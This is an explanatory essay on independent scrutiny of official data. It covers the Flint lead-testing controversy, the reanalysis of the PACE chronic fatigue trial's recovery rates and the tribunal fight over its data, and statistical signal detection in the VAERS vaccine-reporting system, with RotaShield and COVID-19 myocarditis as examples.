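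State officials said their own analysis of blood tests showed no significant change from the previous three years, but it covered the city as a whole and only the period from May 2014 to April 2015. The department's spokesman dismissed the controversy over the water as "near-hysteria".

Others tried to play down the study by pointing out that the share of children with high lead levels had fallen in three of Flint's wards. Respectful Insolence's *Quoth Dave Mastio on the Flint water crisis* (2016) called this cherry-picking, because the share had tripled in the wards at high risk. Lead pipes are not spread evenly through a city, so one would expect an uneven effect.

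Mother Jones' *Finally* (2018) quotes two specialists, Hernán Gómez and Kim Dietrich, who raised a better objection. They found that the average blood lead level had risen by only 0.11 micrograms after the switch. It had risen by 0.12 in 2010–11, when the water had not changed, so they argued that the later increase could not be distinguished from random variation. They also noted that no child in Flint reached 45 micrograms, the level at which doctors are advised to treat lead poisoning.

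Both findings could be true. If one child in 40 had an increase of 4.4 micrograms and the rest had none, the average would rise by 0.11, and the share of children over the threshold could still double. Gómez and Dietrich give a good reason to doubt headlines about a poisoned generation, and Edwards agrees that some journalists exaggerated the harm. But an ordinary fluctuation would be unlikely to follow the lead levels in the water. In Woburn, critics could say that researchers had defined the cluster around cases they already knew about. That complaint is weaker in Flint, because water tests identified the worst areas before blood tests showed the largest increase there.

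### What changed the officials' minds

Edwards and a group of residents announced the results of the kits outside City Hall on 15 September 2015. Hanna-Attisha released her first findings later that month. Flint switched back to Detroit's water on 16 October. The City of Flint's *Quarterly Water Quality Report* (2015) attributes the decision to the reports of lead in children's blood and to expert analysis.

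The same report says that the 90th percentile had been above 5 ppb in two consecutive rounds, and that this called for further action. The official results for those rounds were 6 and 11 ppb, the second calculated without the two missing samples. So even the figures officials had been citing as reassurance gave them a reason to improve the water treatment.

Edwards puts more weight on publicity. He had concluded from an earlier lead scandal in Washington, DC, that data alone would not make an agency act, so his team told journalists the residents' story and ran demonstrations that anyone could follow. When the state would not repeat one experiment, a class of nine-year-olds did it for the local news. All this happened within about six weeks, so no one can say how much each part contributed. The blood tests were probably more persuasive than the kits, because they came from a hospital and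 showed lead in children.

A Task Force appointed by the governor put most of the blame on the state's environmental department. It found that the department had misinterpreted the lead rule, and that its sampling advice might have been technically allowed but "was not designed to detect risks to public health". In a December 2015 letter to the governor, the Task Force said the culture of the drinking-water office was to treat technical compliance as good enough. Edwards goes further, arguing that once the department had failed to require corrosion control, it had a motive to hide any evidence of lead.

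By April 2017 prosecutors had brought 43 charges against 13 state and local officials, some for tampering with evidence. The prosecutions collapsed by 2023 without a trial, so no criminal court decided whether anyone removed the samples in order to pass. But the City of Flint acknowledged in its water report for 2015 that some of the homes it had sampled were not the high-risk sites the rule required.

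### Who speaks for Flint

The state hired Edwards to help with the recovery. Lead levels fell, and in the second half of 2016 the official 90th percentile was 12 ppb, based on 368 samples. In 2017 Edwards's own figures also indicated that Flint's water was back to normal. Officials had told residents once before that the water met the standard, and many did not believe the new results.

Truthdig's *Fraudulence in Flint* accused Edwards of much the same fault he had found in the city's work. His later rounds covered only 138 homes, and his calculation under the lead rule used 34 of them, fewer than the 60 the rule required for a city of Flint's size. He thought 17 of the 34 had lead service lines, and he chose the other 17 at random from older homes without lead pipes. Edwards replied that he had repeated the random selection many times to see whether it affected the result. This was a fair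 check on the second 17 homes, but it could not make up for having so few with lead lines. The much larger official sample supported the same conclusion, though that would not persuade someone who distrusted both samples.

In 2018 a group of residents and activists published an open letter objecting to how Edwards had treated them. He sued three of his critics for defamation, including Melissa Mays, a Flint resident who had gone with Walters to confront state officials in August 2015. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2019. Edwards has complained that outsiders came to Flint to promote their own agendas. His 2015 data had supported what residents were saying, so it was easy to treat him as their spokesman, but nobody had chosen him for that role. The residents had been right in 2015, but that did not mean they were right about the water two years later.

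### The rule in 2026

Flint's 90th-percentile lead level rose from 3 ppb in the first half of 2025 to 6 ppb in the second half, according to the State of Michigan's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026). The state attributes the increase partly to having more businesses in the sample. In 2015, the state had removed a result because it came from a business.

The federal action level is still 15 ppb, though Michigan has had a stricter limit of 12 since 2025. The federal level will fall to 10 ppb under a new rule that utilities must follow by 1 November 2027, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements and action level*. Flint's reported 11 ppb would have exceeded the new level.

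The new rule also makes poor sampling less likely to produce a low result. At homes with lead service lines, utilities must test the first and fifth litres from the tap and use the higher result, because the fifth is more likely to have been standing in the service line. They may no longer tell residents to flush the pipes beforehand. A city with too few high-risk homes must calculate its result from only its highest samples, up to the minimum number required. In 2015, Flint would have used the highest 60 of its 71 samples, and its result would have been the 54th of those, counting from the lowest, which was 20 ppb. Without the two disputed samples, the result would have been 13 ppb, still above the new limit.

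All this depends on knowing where the lead pipes are. WPLG's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026) reported that thousands of water systems still did not know in September 2026. In August, the EPA issued guidance on finding and replacing the pipes, despite objections from environmental groups, according to Willson's *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (2026). Water utilities are challenging the new rule in court, which also requires them to remove lead pipes. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) gave the hearing date as 30 September.

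## The PACE trial: patients who recalculated a recovery rate

Flint's residents could check the city's figures by taking their own water samples, but patients who doubted the PACE trial's results needed records held by a university that was defending those results.

PACE tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS), a disabling illness of unknown cause. Its main symptom is severe fatigue, which exertion typically makes worse. Between 2005 and 2010, researchers randomly assigned 641 patients at six British clinics to four groups. Everyone saw a specialist doctor, and one group had no other treatment. The second group also had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist challenged unhelpful beliefs about symptoms and encouraged more activity. The third had graded exercise therapy (GET), a gradual increase in physical activity.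 The fourth had adaptive pacing, in which patients learned to live within the energy they had.

The Lancet published the main results in 2011. Patients who had CBT or GET reported less fatigue and better physical function after a year than the other two groups. In 2013, White, Goldsmith and colleagues reported in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* that 22% of patients had recovered after CBT and 22% after GET, compared with 8% after pacing and 7% with specialist care alone.

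Many patients found this hard to believe. Action for M.E., a patient charity, had surveyed its members before the trial, and some reported that exercise therapy, and to a lesser extent CBT, had made them worse. *Protocol for the PACE trial* (White, Sharpe and colleagues, 2007) discussed these surveys at length, and the charity's chief executive sat on the trial's management committee, according to *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*. PACE was partly meant to test what patients were reporting.

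A randomised trial is a much better test than a survey of a charity's members, who may be sicker than other patients or more likely to reply if a treatment went badly. One of the charity's own surveys suggested that the harm came from badly run or poorly supervised programmes. But the trial did not cover everyone who might have answered those surveys, because it recruited from outpatient clinics and staff could exclude anyone they thought unable to do the treatments.

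### Two definitions of recovery

The 2007 protocol, written before the researchers had any results, required patients to meet all four of its criteria to count as recovered. By 2013 the researchers had loosened all four.

| Measure | 2007 protocol | 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Fatigue, from 11 questions | Worse than usual on three or fewer | 18 or less on a 33-point scale |
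| Patient's rating of overall change | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | Does not meet the one used for entry to the trial |

The physical-function scale covers ten activities, such as walking 100 metres. Patients get ten points for each activity in which they are not limited, five if they are limited a little, and none if they are limited a lot. They had to score 65 or less to enter the trial. The original recovery threshold of 85 was at least 20 points above any patient's starting score, but the revised threshold of 60 was below the entry limit.

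Suppose a woman joins the trial with slight difficulty in seven of the ten activities. Her score is 3 × 10 + 7 × 5 = 65, which is low enough to enter the trial and high enough to meet that part of the revised recovery definition. A year later she has slight difficulty with an eighth activity, and her score falls to 60. She still meets that part of the definition, even though her physical function has got worse.

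She would not count as recovered on that score alone. The last part of the definition ruled out anyone who still met the entry criteria, which required both poor physical function and worse fatigue than usual on at least six of the 11 questions. But she would no longer meet those criteria if she improved from six questions to five. If she also rated her health "much better", she could count as recovered while more physically limited than when she joined. Probably few people in that position would call themselves much better, but the original definition would have excluded them all.

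White and colleagues said they lowered the threshold because they thought 85 would put about half of working-age adults outside the normal range. They used a sample of English adults with an average score of 84 and a standard deviation of 24, and set the bottom of the normal range at 60, one standard deviation below the average.

This method works reasonably well when scores form a bell curve, but on this scale most healthy people score near the top and a minority of ill people score far below them. If eight people in a group of ten score 95 and two score 40, the average is 84 and the standard deviation is 22. The method then puts the bottom of the normal range at 62, which is 33 points below the score of every healthy person in the group. Only two of the ten people score below 85, even though the average does too.

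*Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection with real data. The English sample included old and chronically ill people. Among adults under about 60 with no significant medical condition, the median score was 100. Patients with mild heart failure averaged 57, close to the new threshold for recovery.

The researchers say they changed the definition before doing the recovery analysis. If so, they could not have tried several definitions and picked the one with the best result. But they have not said exactly when they changed it, so it is unclear whether they already knew how the groups had scored on the same questionnaires. When someone asked the university about the timing, it refused to answer, calling the request vexatious. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's freedom of information law, agreed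 (ICO, 2015).

### The requests for data

To recalculate the recovery rate, patients needed the original definition, which was in the public protocol, and the trial's scores, which were not public. The published percentages were not enough, because a participant had to meet all four parts of the definition, and the number who met all four cannot be calculated from the numbers who met each part. A new survey of patients could not have provided the rate either.

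The first requests failed. In March 2012 Robert Courtney, who later worked on the reanalysis, asked how many patients in each group had got worse. He pointed out that the 2011 paper had counted a gain of 8 points in physical function as an improvement, but only a loss of 20 as a deterioration. The university said it planned to publish the figures he wanted. The First-tier Tribunal (2013), which hears information appeals, allowed it to withhold them until then, accepting that early release might make a journal unwilling to publish them. The regulator's *Decision notice* (ICO, 2013) also upheld the refusal of another request, for all the raw data, because the data were personal.

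Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked for much less in March 2014. *Tribunal orders university to release data from PACE chronic fatigue study* (The BMJ, 2016) reported that he wanted selected scores, without names or other direct identifiers, so that he could carry out the analysis in the original protocol. Queen Mary University of London refused. In October 2015 the regulator, the ICO, ordered release in a second decision (ICO, 2015), and the university appealed. Matthees had no lawyer and relied on written submissions instead of attending the three-day hearing, according to *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data* (Eliot Smith, 2016). The university spent £250,000 on the case, according to *‘We wanted good science’* (Riley, 2016), an article by the chairman of a patient charity.

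*Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*, a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, lists the university's four arguments against releasing the scores. The university claimed that people could identify participants from the scores and that release would breach doctor-patient confidentiality. It also said that release would harm its commercial interests by deterring volunteers and funders, and it relied on a new exemption for continuing research.

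In August 2016 the tribunal ruled against the university by two to one. The new exemption had come into force after Matthees made his request. The majority thought the risk of identification was remote, partly because the university had already shared anonymised data with other scientists. It therefore found no breach of confidence, and it found too little evidence of commercial harm. According to the law blog The IPKat (2016), the third member thought that some NHS staff might be able to identify a participant by combining the scores with other records.

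The researchers' best argument was about consent. White (2016) wrote in *Releasing patient data from the PACE trial for chronic fatigue syndrome* that participants had never agreed to public release, and that many people might refuse to join trials if they had to agree to it. Two participants had in fact withdrawn their consent after an earlier release of about 600 pages of trial material, according to Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016).

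White also wanted anyone who received the data to commit to an analysis plan first, so that they could not keep changing the analysis after seeing the results. This is a sensible condition, but the trial's 2007 protocol already contained such a plan, and Matthees wanted to follow it.

The ruling may be of limited help to anyone who wants to do the same with another trial. The tribunal seemed to think that the exemption for continuing research would have covered the PACE data if it had been in force in time. A university still writing papers from a trial now has a stronger reason to refuse to release the data.

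### The charge of harassment

The university described some of its critics as "vitriolic" and argued that hostile activists might try to identify participants to discredit the trial. The tribunal did not accept this. According to a passage that a reader posted on Retraction Watch, it found that the university's expert witness had "grossly exaggerated" the activists' behaviour, and that the only evidence was of one person heckling a researcher at a seminar. The researcher was Trudie Chalder, one of the trial's leaders, who accepted that people had said unpleasant things about the researchers but said that nobody had threatened them or the participants.

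Some people angry about ME/CFS research did make threats. Richard Smith, a former editor of The BMJ, wrote that someone had phoned his wife to say that "something horrible" would happen to him unless he changed his line on the illness. He still thought withholding the PACE data was a serious mistake. The call had no bearing on whether Matthees could be trusted with anonymised scores, or on whether 60 was a sensible threshold.

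The university also had academic critics. The tribunal majority saw a strong public interest in releasing the data, partly because of the university's "seeming reluctance" to engage with academics who might challenge the findings, as quoted by the ME Association, a patient charity. King's College London, where Chalder worked, had described as vexatious one such academic's request for data from a later PACE paper. An institution that treats its critics as one hostile group can use the behaviour of a few to avoid answering the rest.

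### What the original definition gives

The university released the data in September 2016. Matthees, Courtney and others, including the psychologist Carolyn Wilshire, recalculated the recovery rates.

| Definition | CBT | GET | Pacing | Specialist care alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 paper | 22% | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| 2007 protocol, recalculated | 7% | 4% | Not given separately | 3% |

Wilshire and colleagues counted patients with missing results as not recovered. Without those patients, the rates were 8%, 5% and 3%. Their data covered only one of the protocol's three definitions of the illness, so the true rates under the original definition of recovery may be very slightly lower.

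The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. But each group had about 160 patients, so these rates represent only about 11, 7 and 5 people. If CBT raised recovery from 3% to 7%, a trial of this size would find no significant difference about six times in ten. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from one percentage point fewer recoveries with CBT to nine points more. As with Woburn's leukaemia cases, a result that is not significant is weak evidence of no effect. The reanalysis does show that very few patients recovered by the researchers' original standard, whichever treatment they had.

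The definition of improvement had changed too. Under the published definition, 59% of patients improved with CBT, 61% with GET and 45% with specialist care alone. Under the protocol's definition, the figures were 20%, 21% and 10%, so both therapies still did about twice as well as specialist care alone. The researchers posted their own calculation around the time they released the data, and the percentages agreed, so nobody disputes the arithmetic.

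Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many comparisons are corrected for. Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so statisticians often divide the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The p-values were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for GET. Wilshire and colleagues divided by the six comparisons in the protocol, which gives a limit of 0.008, so neither result was significant. The trial's researchers think the right number is two, which gives a limit of 0.025 and makes both results significant.

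### The researchers' defence

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, argue that there is no generally accepted definition of recovery and that the original one was too strict. Earlier studies had found recovery rates of 23% and 24% after CBT, close to the 22% in PACE. Sharpe and his colleagues tried several definitions, and the rates varied, but CBT and GET always did better than the other treatments. They point out that even in the reanalysis, recovery was roughly twice as common with CBT and GET.

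This is a good defence of the claim that the treatments helped some people, but not of telling patients that more than a fifth recover, because that figure depends on how recovery is defined. Wilshire and colleagues add that the earlier studies defined recovery differently, so their similar rates do not validate the new thresholds.

Sharpe and colleagues also defend the change to the main outcomes. They say they made it on statistical advice, before analysing the data and with the approval of the trial's independent committees, and that a review by Britain's Health Research Authority confirmed this. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) reply in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial* that the researchers treat a protocol as a preliminary plan, whereas Wilshire and Kindlon regard it as a contract. Researchers can have a good reason to change a plan, but readers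 can judge the change much more easily if they see the results under both versions. In this case, it took a court-like hearing to get them.

Even if the researchers had kept to the original definitions, patients would still have rated their own symptoms while knowing which treatment they were getting. The CBT manual described the therapy to them as "a powerful and safe treatment", which might have encouraged them to report feeling better. More objective measures showed little improvement. After a year, patients in the GET group walked about 30 metres further in six minutes than those who had only specialist care, but neither therapy significantly improved fitness or reduced days lost from work or the number of people claiming benefits.

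Sharpe and colleagues reply that pacing took as much therapist time as the other therapies, and that patients initially expected at least as much from it, yet it did no better than specialist care alone. This is strong evidence against a simple placebo effect. It does not rule out an effect from what therapists and manuals told patients later, because the pacing group received no similar promise of recovery.

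The groups no longer differed two and a half years after the trial began. The researchers attribute this to the CBT or GET that many patients in the other groups had received by then. Wilshire and colleagues found no difference among patients who had no further therapy, but those patients had not been randomly chosen, so the comparison cannot show whether the researchers' explanation is right.

### NICE changes its advice

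The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, had recommended CBT and GET for ME/CFS since 2007. In October 2021 it told doctors not to offer GET, and to offer CBT only to help people manage their symptoms, not as a cure.

NICE rated most of the trial evidence as low or very low in quality, partly because patients rated their own symptoms while knowing which treatment they were getting, and partly because trials admitted patients without checking that exertion made their symptoms worse. These problems would have applied to PACE whatever recovery rate it had reported. NICE also considered patients' accounts of harm. The recalculation damaged confidence in the trial, but it was not the main reason for the new advice.

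In 2023 Peter White and about 50 other specialists published a critique of the guideline, alleging eight errors. They objected that NICE had given patient surveys and interviews more weight than trials when it assessed harm, and had recommended energy management, a form of pacing, without good evidence that it worked. NICE stood by its review.

The objection about harm is serious, because surveys cannot separate the effects of a treatment from the ups and downs of an illness. In the trial, serious adverse events, such as admission to hospital for any reason, occurred in 8% of the GET group and 4% of those who received specialist care alone. That difference was significant, but the trial's other measures of harm showed no significant difference. The surveys were a good reason to look for harm, but they could not establish how often GET caused it.

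White and the other critics also said that NICE had misdescribed GET as a programme of fixed increases, when therapists in the trials had agreed each step with the patient. The 2007 protocol partly supports both descriptions, since it mentions set exercise targets and planning each fortnight together. *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, a paper published in April 2025, uses the therapists' manual to argue that the increases were fixed.

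The same paper also criticises the trial's definition of post-exertional malaise, the worsening of symptoms after exertion. The researchers had reported that it improved more with CBT and GET. They defined it as "feeling ill after exertion", whereas patients with ME/CFS can get much worse hours or days after a trivial effort and take a long time to recover. By 2026 most public health bodies, including NICE and the CDC, regarded GET as ineffective for ME/CFS, but a minority of clinicians still supported it and its safety remained in dispute.

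## Vaccine side-effect reports: how an open channel finds real harms and false ones

Anyone can submit a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) or download the reports in it, whereas patients who doubted the PACE trial had to go to a tribunal to see its data. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and vaccines in the United States, run VAERS to find side effects too rare to show up in clinical trials. Dai and colleagues give VAERS as a working example of AIR.

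### Who reports and who reads the reports

Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can report any health problem that follows a vaccination, even if they don't know whether the vaccine caused it. Health professionals have to report certain events, and manufacturers have to report every event they learn of, according to the VAERS website. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, a report contains the vaccine, the dates of the dose and of the first symptoms, and the person's demographic details, illnesses, medicines and earlier reactions.

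CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Standard Operating Procedures for COVID-19* (2021) describes how reports are handled. A contractor's staff read each report and give every symptom a standard medical code. They request medical records for all serious reports, such as those of deaths or hospital stays. FDA staff review the serious reports daily, and CDC staff review all reports of conditions on a watch list. If they find a problem, the FDA can change the vaccine's label, warn the public or make the manufacturer do more research.

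VAERS alone cannot show that a vaccine caused an illness. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* (2025) lists three figures missing from the public database: how many people fell ill, how many had the vaccine, and how often the illness occurs without vaccination (the *background rate*). Investigators get these figures mainly from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses medical records from large healthcare organisations. Those records include vaccinated people who stayed well, so investigators can calculate how often vaccinated people fall ill. For difficult cases, they can consult specialists through the Clinical Immunization Safety Assessment project.

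### RotaShield

In the 1990s rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed about 20. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, in August 1998.

In the trials, five of 10,054 infants who had RotaShield or a similar vaccine developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 infants who had a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, later research found that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so trials of this size would be expected to produce only one or two extra cases. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and officials encouraged doctors to report any cases.

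Intussusception is a type of bowel obstruction. By 2 June 1999, the US vaccine side-effect reporting system, VAERS, had received ten reports of it after rotavirus vaccination, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004). By early July there were 15 rotavirus reports. Thirteen of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 within a week of a dose. On 16 July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine.

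Surprisingly, the number of reports was no higher than one would expect by chance. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June. In New York, before the vaccine existed, hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year. The number who would fall ill in the week after a dose, even if the vaccine were harmless, was therefore about

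1,500,000 × 0.00051 × 7/365 ≈ 15

VAERS had only 11 such cases among infants who had their dose before June, but doctors and parents do not report every case. Iskander and colleagues estimated that about half went unreported, and if so, the 11 reports represented about 22 cases. The timing was also suspicious, though less so than it looks, because a parent is more likely to blame a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago.

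The CDC therefore looked at data that did not depend on anyone's decision to report. In Minnesota, health officials searched for infants hospitalised with intussusception and found three who had fallen ill within a week of a dose. This was a rate of 292 per 100,000 infants per year, almost six times New York's. None of the 15 reports in VAERS came from Minnesota, so these cases were independent evidence. Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare organisation in California, found a similar rate, 314, but from one child.

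Each study was too small to be conclusive. Together they found four cases in the week after a dose, compared with about 0.7 expected at New York's rate. The chance of four or more cases at that rate would be about 0.5%. This is a rough figure because it does not adjust for the infants' ages.

The CDC said the data suggested a causal link but did not establish one. It still recommended a pause, partly because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. Since waiting would do little harm, the CDC did not need much certainty to recommend it.

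Larger studies then found that infants were 30 to 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose as unvaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. By the end of the year VAERS had 112 reports, all of illnesses that began before mid-August. Medical records or the child's doctor confirmed 98 of them, so most of the extra reports that followed the suspension were real cases.

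Withdrawing the vaccine was less obviously right. About four million children are born in the United States each year, and vaccinating all of them might have caused 400 to 800 bowel obstructions, far fewer than the 50,000 hospital stays from rotavirus. Almost all children recover from an obstruction if they are treated promptly. But American officials reasoned that rehydration could prevent most of the disease's severe complications. Worldwide, rotavirus killed about 600,000 children a year, so a poor country might reasonably have kept the vaccine, although it would also have had more trouble treating the obstructions.

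### Comparing one vaccine with others

RotaShield's investigators had a good estimate of the number of doses. When that number is missing, analysts can compare a vaccine's reports with those for other vaccines. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of one vaccine's reports that mention a particular problem, divided by the share for the other vaccines. Suppose VAERS has these reports for a new vaccine:

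| | Hearing loss | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | a = 20 | b = 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Other vaccines | c = 150 | d = 49,850 | 50,000 |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = 1% ÷ 0.3% ≈ 3.3

Hearing loss makes up more than three times as large a share of reports for the new vaccine as for the other vaccines. Under the CDC's 2021 procedures, this is a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from what they would be if hearing loss made up the same share of reports for every vaccine. A value of 4 corresponds to a p-value of just under 0.05. Here it is about 29, so hearing loss easily qualifies as a signal for the new vaccine.

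A PRR of 3.3 does not mean the vaccine triples the risk of hearing loss. If the new vaccine goes mostly to older people and the others mostly to children, it will have more reports of hearing loss even if it is harmless. The CDC therefore adjusts for age where it can and chooses similar vaccines for comparison. The PRR can also miss a harmful vaccine. If a vaccine doubled the risk of every problem, each would still make up the same share of its reports, and every PRR would be 1.

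Publicity can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose a news story about sore arms brings in 8,000 more reports about the new vaccine, none of them about hearing loss. The 20 cases of hearing loss are now 0.2% of the vaccine's reports, the PRR falls to 0.67, and the signal disappears. If the story is instead about hearing loss, and 20 more people report hearing loss that the vaccine didn't cause, the PRR doubles to 6.6.

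If analysts check 1,000 problems that have no connection with a vaccine, about 45 will have a chi-squared value of 4 or more by chance, and about half of those will have more reports than expected. The other two conditions remove some of these false alarms. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of Japanese drug reports, uses the same three conditions and adds a correction for the number of comparisons. For VAERS, the FDA uses a more cautious method that pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1, and it investigates a problem only if the lower end of the ratio's 90% interval is above 2.

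### Comparing groups of people

A vaccine may be safe for most people but not for everyone. In an earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), some of the researchers behind AIR proposed a way to find the group at risk. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed, and flags the group if the ratio is above a threshold, β. If women over 65 are 10% of the people who had a vaccine but file 17.5% of the reports, the ratio is 1.75.

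The women might be suffering more harm, or they might just be more willing to report it. The ratio is the product of the two:

share of reports ÷ share of people exposed = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average number. If the ratio is at least β, and relative reporting is at most b, then

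relative risk ≥ β/b

In the paper's example, the ratio is at least 1.75 and the group over-reports by at most 25%, so its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

The difficulty is that nobody can work out b from the reports alone. Take the chatbot example from the first section, in which younger users filed 300 reports and older users filed 100, although older users had suffered 10,000 harms and younger users only 3,000. If there are as many younger users as older ones, the ratio for younger users is 75/50 = 1.5, which looks like a sign of higher risk. But they report harm 3.25 times as readily as the average user. The bound is therefore 1.5/3.25 = 0.46, which is no evidence of higher risk at all. (Their true relative risk is also 0.46.)

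An assumption of 25% may be too optimistic. Dai and colleagues also tried their test on American mortgage applications, simulating complaints from people lenders had turned down. The group that over-reported most did so by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, depending on who complained.

### How to keep checking without fooling yourself

Reports arrive one at a time, and an agency wants to check after each one. If it used an ordinary 5% significance test every time, it would have many chances to mistake a fluke for a real harm. The researchers' "betting-style" test avoids this problem.

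Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from a particular group. The group is 10% of the people exposed and β is 2, so the gambler wants to know whether its share of reports is above 20%. In a simple version of the test, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

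0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the gambler can expect to break even. If the share is lower, the gambler can expect to lose. In a game like this, the chance that $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the gambler plays. A gambler who does reach $100 therefore has strong evidence that the group's share is above 20%, and it doesn't matter how often anyone looked at the running total.

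If the agency tests many groups, it needs a higher target. With 29 groups and an overall false-alarm risk of 10%, the target is $290. If half of all reports really came from this group, the gambler would reach $290 after about 31 reports. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Dai and colleagues wanted to know how soon their test would have found this. They took the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, put them in the order in which they had arrived, and ran the test on 29 groups defined by age and sex. In every version, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. These are the results for the betting-style test:

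| β | Myocarditis reports needed | Date of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 23 March 2021 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 28 March 2021 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 April 2021 |

The 61 reports cover people of all ages and both sexes. With β at 2, the test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, although most boys that age were not yet eligible for the vaccine. The FDA authorised it for 12- to 15-year-olds two days later.

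The later dates are more convincing because the researchers did not know how readily young men report side effects. If young men did so twice as readily as the average person, a flag at β = 2 would show only that their relative risk was at least 2/2 = 1, which could still mean average risk. A flag at β = 3 would show that it was at least 3/2 = 1.5, and waiting for that flag would have taken only 13 more days.

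A CDC advisory group discussed reports of myocarditis in young people on 17 May 2021, and the FDA added a warning to the vaccines' fact sheets on 25 June. The test would have flagged myocarditis in young men about eight weeks before the discussion and three months before the warning. But Dai and colleagues already knew about the problem when they ran the test, and they say only that it might have found the problem sooner. Before the FDA could justify a warning, someone also had to confirm the diagnoses and compare the number of cases with the background rate.

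The test also has to start with a suspicion of myocarditis, which the researchers suggest could have come from doctors' early accounts of individual cases. The CDC had already put inflammation of the heart on its watch list by January 2021, because COVID-19 itself can cause it. But the weekly table it planned for the conditions on the list grouped everyone from 18 to 49 together, which would have diluted a signal among people in their twenties.

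Agencies can look for problems that nobody suspects by calculating a PRR for every medical code in VAERS and then testing which groups are most affected. The National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025) also lists a study that searched the Vaccine Safety Datalink's medical records for a broad range of problems after COVID-19 vaccination. But a search by code can miss an illness that doctors describe in different ways. The CDC's procedures list more than 20 codes for inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it. If the first few reports were spread across these codes, every code might fall short of the minimum of three cases.

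A bigger weakness of the group test is that some groups get an illness more often with or without a vaccine. An agency that ran the test on heart attack reports would probably flag older people, even if the vaccine had no effect on the heart. Young men are also more prone to myocarditis than most people, so flagging them would not be enough to show that the vaccine was responsible. And if a vaccine harmed every group equally, no group would be over-represented in the reports and the test would miss the harm. Comparing the reports with the background rate would fix both problems.

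### Deaths after vaccination

While COVID-19 vaccines were under emergency authorisation, providers had to report any death after vaccination to VAERS, whatever the cause, according to the VAERS website. A provider who knew that a patient had died of cancer still had to report the death. People often cite the number of deaths in VAERS as the number caused by vaccines, which is an especially bad mistake for COVID-19 vaccines.

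About 4% of Americans over 65 die each year. If ten million of them got an injection of salt water, about 7,700 would die within a week (10,000,000 × 0.04/52). If providers reported only one in ten of those deaths, VAERS would receive about 770 reports of deaths within a week of an injection that could not have caused them.

Investigators have to compare the count of reported deaths with the number expected without the vaccine, and look at the timing and causes. If a vaccine were killing people, there might be a cluster of deaths soon after the dose, or an unusual cause of death. But a count below the expected number doesn't prove that a vaccine is safe. RotaShield was causing bowel obstructions even though there were fewer reports of them than chance predicted.

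Publicity makes the counts even harder to interpret. The CDC warns that when people hear about side effects, they may report any illness that follows a vaccination, and the extra reports can make vaccines seem dangerous. VAERS used to receive nearly 60,000 reports a year, but in 2021 it received about a million, The BMJ reported in 2023. Some increase was inevitable, because Americans received hundreds of millions of doses and providers had to report more than usual. The total doesn't show how much of the rise was due to publicity.

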